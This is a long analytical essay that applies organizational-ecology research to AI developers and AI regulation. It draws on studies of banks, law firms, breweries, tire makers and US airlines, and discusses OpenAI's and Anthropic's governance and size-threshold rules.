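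Marquis and Zhi Huang used this change in *Acquisitions as exaptation*, which covered about 25,000 banks that existed between 1978 and 2001. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011), banks that had started in states with statewide branching were over 43% more likely to buy other banks after deregulation. Marquis and Huang argue that these banks had learned to manage distant offices, and that the same skills later helped them absorb the banks they bought. Bank of America, for example, opened branches in Los Angeles from its base in San Francisco, and built up a network of auditors, regular reporting and common procedures for collecting debts and sorting cheques. Marquis and Huang call this "exaptation", a term from biology for a feature that developed for one purpose and turns out to be useful for another.

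Founding conditions besides the rule mattered too. Banks from states with poor roads and few cities, where branches would have been harder to run, made fewer acquisitions. So did banks from states whose politics had been hostile to large organizations. Marquis and Huang measured this hostility by farms per person, membership of the Grange (a farmers' movement) and votes for Progressive candidates who campaigned against big banks.

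Size is an obvious rival explanation. A bank that could open branches across a whole state would often have been larger by 1978, and larger banks can afford to buy others. The founding rule would still have had a lasting effect, but through money rather than skill. Selection may also have contributed, since banks in branching states that ran their branches badly were probably less likely to survive until 1978. The 43% is a relative figure, so if 2% of banks from the stricter states made an acquisition in a given year, just under 3% of the others would have done so.

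Even so, the result is useful for thinking about regulation, because no state legislature wrote its branching law to decide which banks would be buyers half a century later. The rules in force when a firm is founded can have large effects long afterwards without producing the conduct lawmakers intended.

### What leavers take with them

Founders who have worked elsewhere in the same industry bring habits, contacts and sometimes customers with them, so one firm's founding conditions can affect firms that start much later. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, traced this among 513 Silicon Valley law firms between 1946 and 1996, 333 of which failed.

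Law firms whose founders had left another local firm were about 40% less likely to fail in their first six years than those with no such parent firm, after allowing for size and other differences. Beyond six years there was no clear difference. Founders who had been name partners (those whose names the firm carries) set up firms that resembled the parent more closely in the mix of legal work and the number of junior lawyers per partner.

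The parent firm's risk of failure rose about fourfold when a lawyer left to start a new firm, and the effect took around fourteen years to fade. Phillips controlled for other departures at the same rank, so the loss of a lawyer does not explain the whole effect. But lawyers may also be more likely to start their own firm when they see that their employer is in trouble.

Founders also seem to carry over bad habits from the parent firm. Firms whose founders came from a failed parent were about twice as likely to fail as other offspring. Having a large parent helped firms started by junior leavers but not those started by name partners, perhaps because senior people bring routines that suit a large organization but burden a small one. There was weak evidence that firms with founders from several parents also failed more often.

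The economist Steven Klepper found something similar among early American car makers. The most successful firms produced the most spin-offs, and these did better than most other newcomers. He thought that many spin-offs began when employees could not persuade their managers to pursue an idea. This complicates the idea that spin-offs inherit their parents' practices, because people who leave over a disagreement will probably copy most of what the parent does but deliberately depart from it on the disputed point.

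*Imprinting through inheritance* compared how inclined different generations of firms were to pursue new ventures. The conditions of an era strongly influenced the first generation but had no influence on later ones, each of which resembled the generation before it. If this holds more widely, a requirement that a government places on the first firms in an industry could reach later firms through their founders, though its effect would probably weaken with each generation.

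### OpenAI's structure since 2015

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donors' pledges, and said it aimed to benefit humanity without needing to earn a financial return. In 2019 it decided it needed far more money than donors would give, so it set up a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit's board controlled this company.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board still had its legal power, but could not use it against the combined wishes of staff and investors.

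In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there. That October the company removed its cap on returns and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares and kept the right to appoint the company's directors.

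Within ten years, OpenAI replaced its founding position on profit, moving from no profit to capped returns and then to uncapped returns. The nonprofit's control weakened but did not disappear. The mission's wording has changed little, but it is so broad that it is hard to say what would count as abandoning it.

Imprinting explains part of this. A charity's right to appoint the directors of one of the world's most valuable companies makes little sense except as a holdover from 2015. The right survived largely because outside officials had legal authority over a charity's assets. Habit does not seem to have preserved it, since the company's leaders tried to end it.

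### Anthropic as OpenAI's offspring

Anthropic's founders held senior positions at OpenAI before they left, and the company looks much as Phillips's findings would suggest. It trained the same kind of large language model and came to sell it in similar ways. Its governance differed because it was a public benefit corporation from its start in 2021 and never had to convert from a nonprofit. This fits Klepper's account of spin-offs, in which founders keep the parent's methods and change what they disagreed with. OpenAI's enormous growth after they left does not fit the expected effect on the parent.

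In 2023 Anthropic also announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust appears to have lasted, but the trustees have not had a public confrontation with management like the one at OpenAI in 2023, so it is unclear how much power they would have in practice.

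Anthropic announced both its trust and its promise to pause in 2023, but the promise lasted less than three years. Timing therefore can't explain why only the trust survived. A more likely reason is that the trust has a legal form and its own trustees, while the company could rewrite its safety policy by itself.

A stock-market listing would test both companies' structures. A listed company can still give a foundation or trust special rights over its board, but new shareholders seeking growth may want to remove those rights. They would need a supermajority to do so at Anthropic, and might again have to deal with the attorneys general at OpenAI.

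### Conditions at entry

Setting conditions when a developer starts has clear advantages, because a new firm has few staff whose careers depend on the existing arrangements and can hire people who accept the conditions. The Stanford results suggest that changing such arrangements later may seriously harm a firm. But they concern young firms that changed their own arrangements, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a government imposes a change on a large company.

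Conditions imposed at entry also come too late for the developers that already lead the field, and they could protect those developers from competition if only newcomers had to meet them. Founding may not be the only chance to influence a firm, though, because Marquis and Tilcsik's definition allows for later periods of transition when an organization is open to influence again. OpenAI's restructuring looks like such a period. Ten years after its founding, the company wanted something it could not easily get without the attorneys general, who were able to insist that the nonprofit keep control.

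## What room do dominant firms leave for specialists?

Large firms usually leave some room at the edges of a market, and they may leave more as they grow. Carroll proposed this idea, which ecologists call resource partitioning, in a 1985 paper on newspapers. It could explain why small firms sometimes multiply in old industries dominated by a few giants, a pattern the basic density model handles badly.

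### How a market divides

The theory assumes that a firm's cost per unit falls as its output grows. It also assumes that the market has a rich centre, where many customers want similar things, and thin edges, where a few want something unusual. Generalists compete for the centre because that is where they can grow. The largest has the lowest costs and drives out the others, but it doesn't take over all their customers.

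Suppose 100,000 beer drinkers are spread over nine tastes from very light to very strong, in groups of 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 26,000, 20,000, 10,000, 5,000 and 2,000. Each brewery makes a beer that appeals to five neighbouring tastes. Brewery A covers the five lightest, B the middle five and C the five strongest. Drinkers who can choose between breweries split evenly among them. B sells to about 38,700 people, and A and C to about 30,700 each. B therefore has lower costs and cuts its price, and A and C eventually close.

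B now has 86,000 customers, but 14,000 drinkers at the two ends have no beer they like. If B made its beer one step stronger, it would gain 5,000 of them and lose 10,000 customers at the lighter end. A small brewery that can survive on 7,000 customers could open at either end, and B would have little reason to respond. The largest firm has more than doubled in size, while generalists' share of drinkers has fallen from 100% to 86%.

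The theory therefore predicts that as a market becomes more concentrated, all but the very largest generalists will fail more often, and specialists will open more often and fail less. Carroll suggested measuring a generalist's disadvantage by the ratio of the largest firm's size to its own. The firms most at risk are then medium-sized ones that compete for the centre of the market without matching the leader's costs, while specialists can be far smaller and safer.

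In the density model, a new industry of 40 small firms has the same density as an old industry of 40 firms dominated by four giants. Hannan and Carroll argued in 1992 that the two differ greatly, because only the old industry has pockets of customers whom the giants ignore.

### When the edges stay closed

*Niche width and scale in organizational competition* (Carroll and Kovács, 2010) uses a computer model to work out when a market divides between large generalists and small specialists. This happens only when size brings a strong advantage and serving a broad range of customers is costly. If size brings a strong advantage but breadth costs little, large firms dominate the whole market. If breadth is costly but size brings little advantage, narrow firms proliferate. In the beer example, B would have taken the whole market if it could have made nine beers as cheaply as one.

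The edges of the market also have to contain enough customers to support a firm, and specialists have to be able to reach them. Finally, a specialist needs some protection against a large firm that decides to copy it. Carroll's later work on brewing suggests that customers' opinion of the producer can provide this protection, even when the product is easy to copy.

### Brewers

The number of American breweries fell to 43 in 1983, passed 400 in 1995 and was above 1,400 by mid-2000. Nearly all the newcomers were small specialists. Their combined market share was still minimal around 1990, so resource partitioning changed the number of firms long before it changed which firms sold most of the beer.

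The large brewers noticed that sales of specialty beer were doubling every year while total beer sales were flat, and brought out specialty beers of their own. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, some of these were as good as the small brewers' beers and more consistent, but they did not stop the growth in small breweries. Many drinkers wanted beer from a small, independent producer, so some large brewers hid their ownership of specialty labels, which enthusiasts then exposed.

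Carroll and Swaminathan (2000) concluded in *Why the microbrewery movement?* that brewers compete on identity as well as cost. AcaWiki's summary of the study gives the example of contract brewers, which sell specialty beer but rent someone else's equipment to make it. Drinkers may regard such a firm as less authentic than a microbrewery even if they can't taste the difference. In UC Davis' *Research Offers Caution for Craft Breweries*, Swaminathan advised successful small brewers to expand cautiously, because an authentic identity with local drinkers was a key part of their success.

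Identity protects small firms only where customers value it. Small airlines advertise their ties to larger ones, as American Eagle does with American Airlines, presumably because passengers find a large airline reassuring. Drinkers in Hong Kong associate home brewing with uneven quality and poor hygiene.

Resource partitioning explains why there was room for small breweries, but concentration alone cannot explain the timing of the brewing revival, since the industry had been consolidating for decades before 1983. Many American states legalised brewpubs in the 1980s and 1990s, which must have helped. Others have credited ready-made brewing equipment and richer drinkers with more varied tastes, though Carroll thought these explained the revival poorly. Garavaglia and Swinnen (2017), in *The Craft Beer Revolution*, describe craft brewing as an international change that ended a century of consolidation,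 so American law can be only part of the explanation. The early microbreweries also gained from each other's presence, as new kinds of organization do in the density model.

### Newspapers, banks and other tests

Carroll listed supporting tests on newspapers, winemaking, cars, computer chips, medical imaging equipment and banking. The banking test was Alessandro Lomi's 1995 study of the founding of Italian cooperative banks. These tests show that the pattern is not limited to beer, but Carroll invented the theory, and his list includes neither effect sizes nor failed tests.

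Most of this research takes concentration as given and examines what happens to specialists. Boone, Carroll and van Witteloostuijn (2002), in *Resource distributions and market partitioning*, used Dutch daily newspapers from 1968 to 1994 to study why generalists became concentrated. They attributed this concentration to how the market's resources were distributed. The large central groups of drinkers play the same role in the beer example.

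American community banks provide a more revealing test because researchers could compare different kinds of buyer. In *Vive la Résistance*, Marquis and Lounsbury (2007) studied US communities from 1994 to 2002, after a federal law removed most remaining barriers to interstate banking. National banks bought many local banks while people founded many new community banks.

Economists argued that bank mergers create an opening for new banks. Large banks devote less of their money to small-business loans and give their loan officers less discretion, so small customers wait longer for a decision, and a new bank can win them. However, Marquis and Lounsbury found that new banks followed purchases by large national banks but not purchases by local ones, which suggests that mergers in general do not create this opening. This pattern was stronger in communities with many banking professionals, some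 of whom had left the merging banks.

Marquis and Lounsbury concluded that local bankers were defending the idea that a community should control its own banks. Local advertisements told people not to "give your money to strangers". The finding counts against the simplest economic explanation, but a national bank is also larger and more remote than a local buyer, so it probably cut more small loans and lost more managers. Neglected customers and managers free to start new banks could explain much of the result, even if no one was defending local control on principle.

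In either case, bank mergers helped create the firms that replaced the ones they removed. This may happen less often in AI. The buyers of banks mainly wanted customers and branches, and many experienced managers left. In the 2024 deals with Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, the larger companies wanted the staff, so the people best placed to start a replacement joined those companies.

### Specialist AI developers

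Training a general model costs the same whether a thousand or a hundred million people use it, so larger developers have a clear advantage. The centre of the market consists of tasks that nearly every business has, such as writing, coding and summarising documents. Medium-sized developers of general models should therefore be in the most danger, and Inflection's move from building the largest models to selling AI to businesses looks like a retreat from the centre.

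Some specialists work on a narrow task. Deutschlandfunk's *Aufholen gegen ChatGPT?* (2026) reported that the German company DeepL competes in translation by handling specialist vocabulary, for instance in legal documents. In TechRadar's *How Europe can compete with the US and China on AI*, two Accenture executives wrote that the European Patent Office uses a purpose-built model of one billion parameters, tiny by current standards, to process 400,000 pages a day with an error rate below 1%.

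The founder of a specialist AI company argued in TechRadar's *Building the case for specialized AI* that large developers concentrate on features millions of people will use, and so neglect problems like planning blasts in a quarry. He has a business to promote, but his reasoning matches the beer example. Models for languages with few speakers could survive for the same reason. General models already handle many languages, though, so a national developer would need better local data or a public customer that wanted a domestic supplier.

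Open-weight developers are a different case because most of their leading models are general-purpose, but they offer customers more control. Customers can run Mistral's models on their own servers, so sensitive data never leaves the company. In GZERO Media's *What is the "AI race" anyway?*, the analyst Heather West said that Chinese models were four to eight months behind the American frontier but cheaper and good enough for most tasks. She added that some customers fear new American export controls and trust that a model they host themselves will remain available. Deutschlandfunk reported that the US government had cut off other countries' access to an American model in the summer of 2026.

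Developers outside the United States have an advantage similar to that of small brewers, in that dominant American firms can't copy it. An American developer can publish a model's weights, as Meta has done, but it can't become a company outside American jurisdiction. The comparison is inexact because a drinker's attachment to a local brewery is partly sentimental, while a foreign customer's fear of losing access is practical.

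Not all specialists want to stay at the edge of the market. *Streit um KI-Souveränität in Europa* (2026) reports that the heads of Mistral and DeepL called for European frontier models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that a Europe that only built applications on foreign models would be left with "leftovers". Max Junestrand, head of the Swedish legal-software company Legora, dismissed trying to catch up as wishful thinking and preferred to make money from the technology as it is. Resource partitioning theory holds that specialists can live on the resources large generalists leave, and it supports Junestrand's doubts about the prospects of a medium-sized generalist.

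### Could general models take the edges too?

The Accenture executives also reported that about 90% of more than 9,000 tasks they analysed did not need a frontier model. This is weaker evidence for specialists than it seems, because a large developer can sell a small, cheap version of its general model for the same tasks. Breadth also seems to cost AI developers much less than it costs a brewery, since one model can draft contracts and write code without a second factory. In Carroll and Kovács's model, a strong size advantage and a low cost of breadth together lead to large firms everywhere.

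Large developers may also have a stronger reason than large brewers to move outwards. Narayanan and Kapur (2026) argue in *Up the Stack* that leading models are so similar, and customers can switch so easily, that competition will push the price of using a model towards the cost of running it. They compared AI with six capital-intensive industries, including railways, telecoms and aviation, and found that the firms building the infrastructure rarely kept much of the value. Business software, by contrast, has sustained gross margins of 75% or more for decades.

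Narayanan and Kapur expect AI developers to seek higher margins by selling applications, placing their systems inside customers' businesses and making it costly to leave. Resource partitioning theory assumes that the firms that win the centre of a market will stay there. If the centre is barely profitable, they will also want specialised markets such as legal software and quarry planning. Narayanan and Kapur's argument is a forecast, and large firms often fail when they enter such markets, but it is a good reason not to assume that specialists will find room in AI as they did in brewing.

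Specialists also have trouble reaching customers. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monoliths* for many specialist models, with software that sends each question to the most suitable one. But they concede that most people use a single general-purpose assistant, which keeps better specialist models from gaining users. Most of the researchers work for Martian, a company that builds such routing software, so their concession is more credible than their recommendation.

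*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible markets, depending on whether models become interchangeable and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | Capital needed | Position of smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | More firms catch up, and applications gain value |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Few can build models, but application developers have an opening |
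| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general uses | Low | Lasting advantages in fields with private data |
| Big AI | No | High | Application developers risk being squeezed |

Of the four scenarios, Specialized Frontiers is the closest to resource partitioning. But a divided market would more likely combine it with Big AI, because the theory requires the centre of the market to be expensive and the edges cheap. Gahntz thinks only Big AI would justify the leading developers' valuations. He also expects chip and computing providers to do well in all four scenarios, so even a market full of specialists could depend on a few suppliers.

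The most likely outcome is probably that general models take over the edges of the market where a competent answer is enough, while specialists keep those where a customer insists on control or where the useful data belong to someone who won't share them.

### What a size threshold leaves out

Several laws apply their strictest AI rules only above a certain level of computing power or revenue. Suppose a government in the beer example regulates every brewery with more than 30,000 customers. At first the rule covers three breweries and all the drinkers. After A and C close, it covers one brewery and 86% of the drinkers. Because of concentration, inspectors have less work, but part of the market is now outside the rule.

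Rules based on the size of the training run can leave out small models, which is acceptable when those models are also limited. An error by a patent office's model could harm an applicant, but the office can correct it. Medical regulators can judge a model that reads X-rays by the same standards they apply to other medical products, however small its developer. Rules about use suit these cases better.

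It is much less acceptable when the specialist's subject is dangerous. A small model built to find software flaws or design proteins could be more dangerous in its field than a far larger general model. If open-weight models reach a capability four to eight months after the regulated developers, regulating those developers delays the capability's spread but does not prevent it. A few months may be enough to repair software flaws that the leading models have found, but not to develop and stockpile a vaccine. A government also cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

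Strict rules for large developers could also create a niche for specialists. If every large developer has to refuse the same requests, a small developer could attract the people they turn away by building a reputation for refusing nothing. Large developers could not copy it without breaking the rules. Suppose only 14% of users go to such developers, but each is ten times as likely as other users to cause serious harm. About 62% of the expected harm would then come from the part of the market the rules do not cover.

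## How do changes in technology decide which firms survive?

A large firm's lead often depends on skills that a new technology can make worthless, and when that happens, newcomers tend to take over. Established firms usually keep their lead when the new technology builds on what they already know. Researchers agree less about what causes shakeouts, in which most producers of a fairly new product disappear, often while its sales are still growing.

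### The technology cycle

The management scholars Anderson and Tushman proposed in 1990 that technology develops in cycles. A cycle begins with a technological break, an advance so large that no improvement to the old technology can match it. An era of ferment follows, in which rival versions of the new technology compete with each other and with the old one. The ferment ends when most producers adopt the same basic architecture, called the dominant design. Firms then make small improvements to it until the next break.

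They tested this on cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. Unless patents got in the way, a single standard generally emerged after each break, and sales always peaked after the standard emerged. The first version of a new technology never became the standard, and the design that did performed below the best then available. Most technical progress came in the period of ferment between a break and the new standard, not in the calmer periods. The study covers only three industries, though, and two of them make fairly uniform materials.

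*Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design* predicted that rival designs would compete for longer after a technological break that made existing skills useless than after one that built on them. It also predicted that newcomers would set the standard in the first case and older firms in the second. The study found that both the length of this competition and the kind of firm that set the standard depended on how the break affected existing skills.

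### Who leads after a break

*Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, a 1986 study of airlines, cement makers and minicomputer manufacturers, distinguishes technological breaks that destroy the value of firms' existing skills from those that build on them. Quartz watches, for example, made the skills of mechanical watchmakers irrelevant, while better jet engines built on what engine makers already knew. According to AcaWiki's summary, the study's main predictions held, including that skill-destroying breaks bring in more new firms. The evidence on skill-destroying breaks comes only from cement and minicomputers, because the airlines had none.

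Utterback (1993), in *Radical Innovation*, pooled 46 technological breaks from earlier case studies and recorded whether each came from inside or outside the industry. Outsiders included large companies from other industries, such as General Motors when it entered locomotives.

| Effect on existing skills | Breaks | From outside the industry | From established firms | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
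| Destroyed them | 29 | 23 | 4 | 2 |
| Built on them | 17 | 4 | 10 | 3 |

Among the clear cases, outsiders introduced 85% of the technological breaks that destroyed existing skills and 29% of those that built on them. Outsiders were also more likely to introduce a break when the product was assembled from parts, like a calculator, rather than uniform, like glass, and when the break enlarged the market instead of just replacing an existing product. Outsiders introduced all five classified breaks that met all three conditions, and established firms introduced all seven that met none.

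Utterback's three conditions sort his cases more neatly than they should. He took the conditions from the same studies that supplied many of the cases, and he doubted that a larger and more representative sample would sort so perfectly. Researchers may also more readily judge that a technological break destroyed skills once they know that the old firms lost. But the categories don't simply record who won. Utterback classed float glass as skill-destroying although an established glassmaker, Pilkington, introduced it, and the electric typewriter as skill-building although it came from an outsider, IBM.

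Established firms often fail even though they know the new technology well. Utterback found that most threatened firms take part in it, and some have leading positions, but they keep making their largest commitments to the old one. The computer maker DEC kept developing its existing workstations alongside ones with a new kind of processor, while its rival Sun switched completely and did better. In disk drives, established firms led expensive improvements to components, on which IBM alone spent $300 million. Newcomers led the move to smaller drives, which cost far less to develop but did not suit the established firms' main customers.

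### Why most firms disappear

One explanation of shakeouts is the emergence of a dominant design. Before then, firms avoid buying specialised machinery that could soon be obsolete, and newcomers can enter with a new version of the product. Afterwards, firms compete to make the standard product cheaply, and those that are bad at this leave. Utterback and Fernando Suárez found in 1993 that the number of producers generally began to fall around the time the dominant design emerged, though AcaWiki's *Innovation, competition, and industry structure* reports exceptions. In *Dominant designs and the survival of firms* (1995), Suárez and Utterback analysed survival in six industries and concluded that the evolution of technology helps to explain which firms last.

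Klepper, the economist who studied car makers' spin-offs, thought a shakeout needed no dominant design. In his model, firm i has an average cost of

cᵢ = c − aᵢg(rᵢ)

Here c is a cost common to all firms, r is what the firm spends on research, and a is how good it is at research. The function g rises with research spending, but at a decreasing rate. A large firm gains more from the same research because it applies the cost saving to more units.

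Suppose spending r thousand dollars cuts the cost of each tire by 0.1√r dollars. A firm making 10,000 tires does best to spend $250, which saves 5 cents a tire. A firm making 100,000 does best to spend $25,000, which saves 50 cents a tire. In the model, every firm can copy each improvement for free one period later, but by then the large firm has made another. Prices fall until no newcomer can make a profit, so entry stops. The large firms keep growing, and the latest and least able entrants have to leave. Early entrants have an advantage because they have had longer to grow.

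American tire making is the best-documented case. Buenstorf and Klepper's *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation* counts 157 producers in 1917, 278 in 1922, 122 in 1929 and 49 in 1950. Output grew strongly until 1929, so falling demand did not cause the first years of the decline. About 8% of firms left the industry each year from 1905 to 1922, and about 20% each year from 1922 to 1930.

Klepper's basic model doesn't explain why 249 firms entered the tire industry between 1917 and 1922. Buenstorf and Klepper attribute this to the cord tire, which used parallel threads instead of cross-woven fabric and so lasted longer and burst less often. Only ten firms made it in 1917, when it had 10% of sales and an uncertain future. Some established firms were slow to adopt it, which left an opening for newcomers. In 1923 the balloon tire, a wide, low-pressure design, made cord tires much more attractive,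 and by 1925 nearly all tires sold had cords. More than half of the 1917–1922 entrants lasted less than five years.

Tire makers' patents on processes and machinery had been rising since 1910 and passed their product patents by 1915. The balloon tire is an obvious candidate for the industry's dominant design, but if it was, the shift from product to process innovation should have come around 1923. This is good evidence against the idea that firms wait for a standard before they invest in production, but weaker evidence that the standard was irrelevant. Firms that already made cord tires, the winning design, in 1920 had a 52% lower risk of leaving the industry each year afterwards, though well-run firms may have been more likely both to adopt the design early and to survive.

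In *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994), Jovanovic and MacDonald attributed the shakeout in the tire industry to the Banbury mixer, a 1916 machine for mixing rubber that favoured larger plants. Buenstorf and Klepper found only six patents on rubber mixing by tire makers before 1925, compared with 43 on cord tires by 1925. However, the mixer's supplier helped buyers adapt it, so it could have changed the industry without producing many patents. A stronger objection to the mixer explanation is that the leading tire makers were much larger than they needed to be to reach the lowest production cost.

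Early entrants to the tire industry were much more likely to become leaders. Klepper counted 11 leaders among the 105 firms that entered between 1901 and 1911, but only 5 among the 406 that entered between 1912 and 1925. The early leaders in television came from radio. Of the 265 radio producers in business when television began, the larger and more experienced ones were more likely to enter television, and they lasted longer.

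Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, compared shakeouts, or collapses in the number of producers, in the car, tire, television and penicillin industries. They concluded that neither dominant designs nor single inventions had triggered the shakeouts. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, process innovation in televisions and penicillin was greatest at the start and then declined, the reverse of what the dominant-design account predicts. None of the theories they compared fitted all four industries perfectly.

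A review by Murmann and Frenken (2006) found that researchers still had to resolve basic conceptual and empirical problems before they could determine what effects dominant designs have. Klepper's account fits the evidence from the tire industry better, but both processes could easily operate together. Research advantages could determine which firms become large, while a dominant design speeds the exit of the others.

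### Breaks in AI since 2017

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski propose in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI develops through long quiet periods and sudden breaks. They date the present era from the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. They identify breaks within this era at GPT-3 in June 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in September 2024.

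One paper defines a technological break as a moment when the entropy of AI use rises faster than some threshold. Entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly use is spread, with p as the share of each combination of system and setting. The paper leaves measuring it to future work, so its claim that ChatGPT passed the threshold is untested. The definition would also miss the second half of a takeover. If a new design replaces an old one, entropy rises from 0.33 when the new design has 10% of use to 0.69 when it has half, then falls back to 0.33 when it has 90%. Entropy also falls when a market settles on one standard, so the definition would never register that change.

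Their supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. They cite a measure of AI capability that grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Growth accelerated, but 8 points a year is not a quiet period. The dates of the breaks they list are still useful, though it is an open question whether the periods between them differ in kind.

The transformer made much of the work on earlier language systems obsolete, but people who knew how to train neural networks could still use that knowledge. Large-scale pretraining, in which a developer trains one general model on an enormous amount of text before adapting it, was more destructive to existing skills because it reduced the value of building a separate system for each task. It also enlarged the market. Utterback found that outsiders usually lead under these conditions, as OpenAI and later Anthropic did ahead of much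 larger companies. Google had invented the transformer but also had a search business to protect, so it resembled the threatened firms he described that had strong positions in the new technology.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning mostly built on existing skills. It starts from a pretrained model, so firms that could already pretrain had an advantage. The same is largely true of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all strong before o1 and still led in late 2026. Even DeepSeek, whose reasoning model helped cause a $589 billion fall in share values in January 2025, was an existing developer that had been training large models since 2023.

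### Does AI have a dominant design?

The combination of a transformer, large-scale pretraining and later reinforcement learning looks like a dominant design, because most leading developers use it. Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* lists signs of a dominant design that George White suggested, such as lifting a basic technical limit and making other improvements more valuable. The transformer does both, since it lets developers make good use of more chips and data. The 2017 version was built for translation and differs from today's models, which is consistent with the finding that the first version never becomes the standard.

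If the transformer had settled the design, entry should have slowed, but four of the main developers started in 2023. The standard may have emerged later, or a shared architecture may matter less than having the money to use it. Products are also still changing. Big Technology reported that Anthropic mostly sold access to its models in mid-2025, but that a year later its own products had become a large part of its business. Developers could therefore agree on how to build a model while still competing over what customers buy.

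### Changes at the top

The lead in AI can pass from one developer to another within weeks, as it did between Anthropic and Google in the autumn of 2026. Open-weight models follow several months behind.

The leading firm in an industry can change often even when newcomers have little chance of breaking in. Goodrich's share of the tire market fell from 21% in the first decade of the twentieth century to 7% in the 1920s, while Goodyear's rose from 4% to 29%. Yet the same five firms were the largest throughout, and their combined share grew from 54% to 66%. The market for chip-printing equipment was more open to newcomers, because no firm that led in one generation of machines was prominent in the next. AI in late 2026 looks more like the tire industry, with the lead passing among a few developers that were already near the top.

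The time open-weight models take to catch up with the leading models is roughly the imitation delay in Klepper's model. It gives a leader several months to earn more from each advance, and the developers with the most customers earn the most. This suggests a shakeout, and Jovanovic and Tse (2006) found in *Creative Destruction in Industries* that shakeouts tend to come sooner where technical progress is fast. But Klepper's model assumes that a firm leaves as soon as it stops making a profit. Developers with rich parent companies can keep operating at a loss, so they could delay a shakeout for years, although the developers with the most customers would still have the advantage that causes it.

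### When to write the rules

If a government had tried to prevent burst tires in 1917 by requiring a minimum number of cross-woven threads, nine tenths of the tires on sale would have met the rule, but it would have kept out the safer cord tire. A rule requiring each tire to last a certain distance without bursting would have let both designs compete.

AI rules written during the ferment carry the same risk. A rule that counted only the computing power used in pretraining would favour developers who add capability afterwards through reinforcement learning. A rule that models must reason in readable text would help inspectors but shut out other designs, including any that proved safer. That rule might be justified if inspectors had no other way to check a model. Rules about results avoid this risk in principle, but they need good tests, and AI tests go out of date quickly.

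Waiting also has drawbacks. By 1931 the four largest tire makers had 79% of the market. They would have been easier to inspect than 278 firms, but they could also have resisted a rule more effectively, and closing one would have disrupted the supply of tires. Conditions on entry would have achieved little by then, because only about two firms a year entered between 1926 and 1950.

If Klepper is right, a government can't use the arrival of a dominant design or a fall in the number of firms to decide when to act. The five leading tire makers were already the largest before 1910, but the number of firms didn't peak until 1922, at 278. A regulator who took that number as evidence that the industry was still open would have been about twelve years too late.

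## What happened to US airlines after entry was opened in 1978?

More than a hundred new airlines started in the 25 years after Congress opened the industry in 1978, but few lasted. Accident rates kept falling, probably in part because Congress ended economic regulation, which controlled who could fly a route and what they could charge, but kept the safety certification that airlines needed to show they were fit to fly.

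### Before 1978

*How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) describes how the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) controlled routes, fares, subsidies and mergers from 1938. The CAB let the sixteen existing national airlines, called trunk carriers, keep their routes and never admitted another. It let in some "local service" airlines after the Second World War, mostly on feeder routes, but by 1978 they still had less than 10% of traffic. Traffic grew more than a hundredfold between 1938 and 1978, yet mergers reduced the sixteen trunk carriers to eleven. In 1958, a single airline carried at least 90% of the passengers on 23 of the 100 busiest routes, and two airlines together carried that share on another 57.

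The Board also weakened selection among the airlines it had admitted by giving profitable new routes to struggling carriers and unprofitable ones to healthy carriers. Because airlines couldn't compete on price, they competed by adding flights, and in the early 1970s more than half of all seats were empty. The Board had no power over flights within a single state, so reformers could compare its fares with unregulated ones. In the mid-1960s, Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco, while the lowest fare between Boston and Washington, a route only 59 miles longer, was $24.65.

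The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its predecessors handled safety separately from the Board's route awards. They certified aircraft and oversaw how airlines operated them.

### What the Act changed

The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 phased out the Civil Aeronautics Board's power over routes and fares by January 1983 and closed the Board by 1985. It left the FAA's safety rules unchanged and kept subsidies for flights to small communities, which were supposed to be temporary but still exist.

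Entry was still not completely free after 1978. A new airline had to satisfy the FAA, find space at airports and have American owners. It also had to file regular reports on its traffic and finances, which is why researchers have a nearly complete register of airlines.

### Entry, failure and merger

Jordan's *Airline Entry Following U.S. Deregulation* lists 129 airlines that began interstate passenger service with jets between 1979 and 2003. *The Economist* had put the number of newcomers at 34. Jordan's figure is larger partly because it includes former charter, cargo, commuter and intrastate airlines, as well as some affiliated with bigger carriers, so not all 129 were independent new companies.

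Borenstein and Rose give survival figures for three groups.

| Group | Airlines at the start | Still flying in the early 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers with CAB authority in 1978 | 23 | 6 |
| Newcomers by 1984 | 47 | 2 |
| Independent newcomers, 1993–95 | 18 | 2 |

Only seven of the 47 early newcomers were still operating in 1990. Assuming they started in 1982 on average, about a fifth of those remaining disappeared each year. The older carriers disappeared at about 4% a year between 1978 and 2011, counting mergers as well as closures. The periods differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that new airlines were far more likely to disappear.

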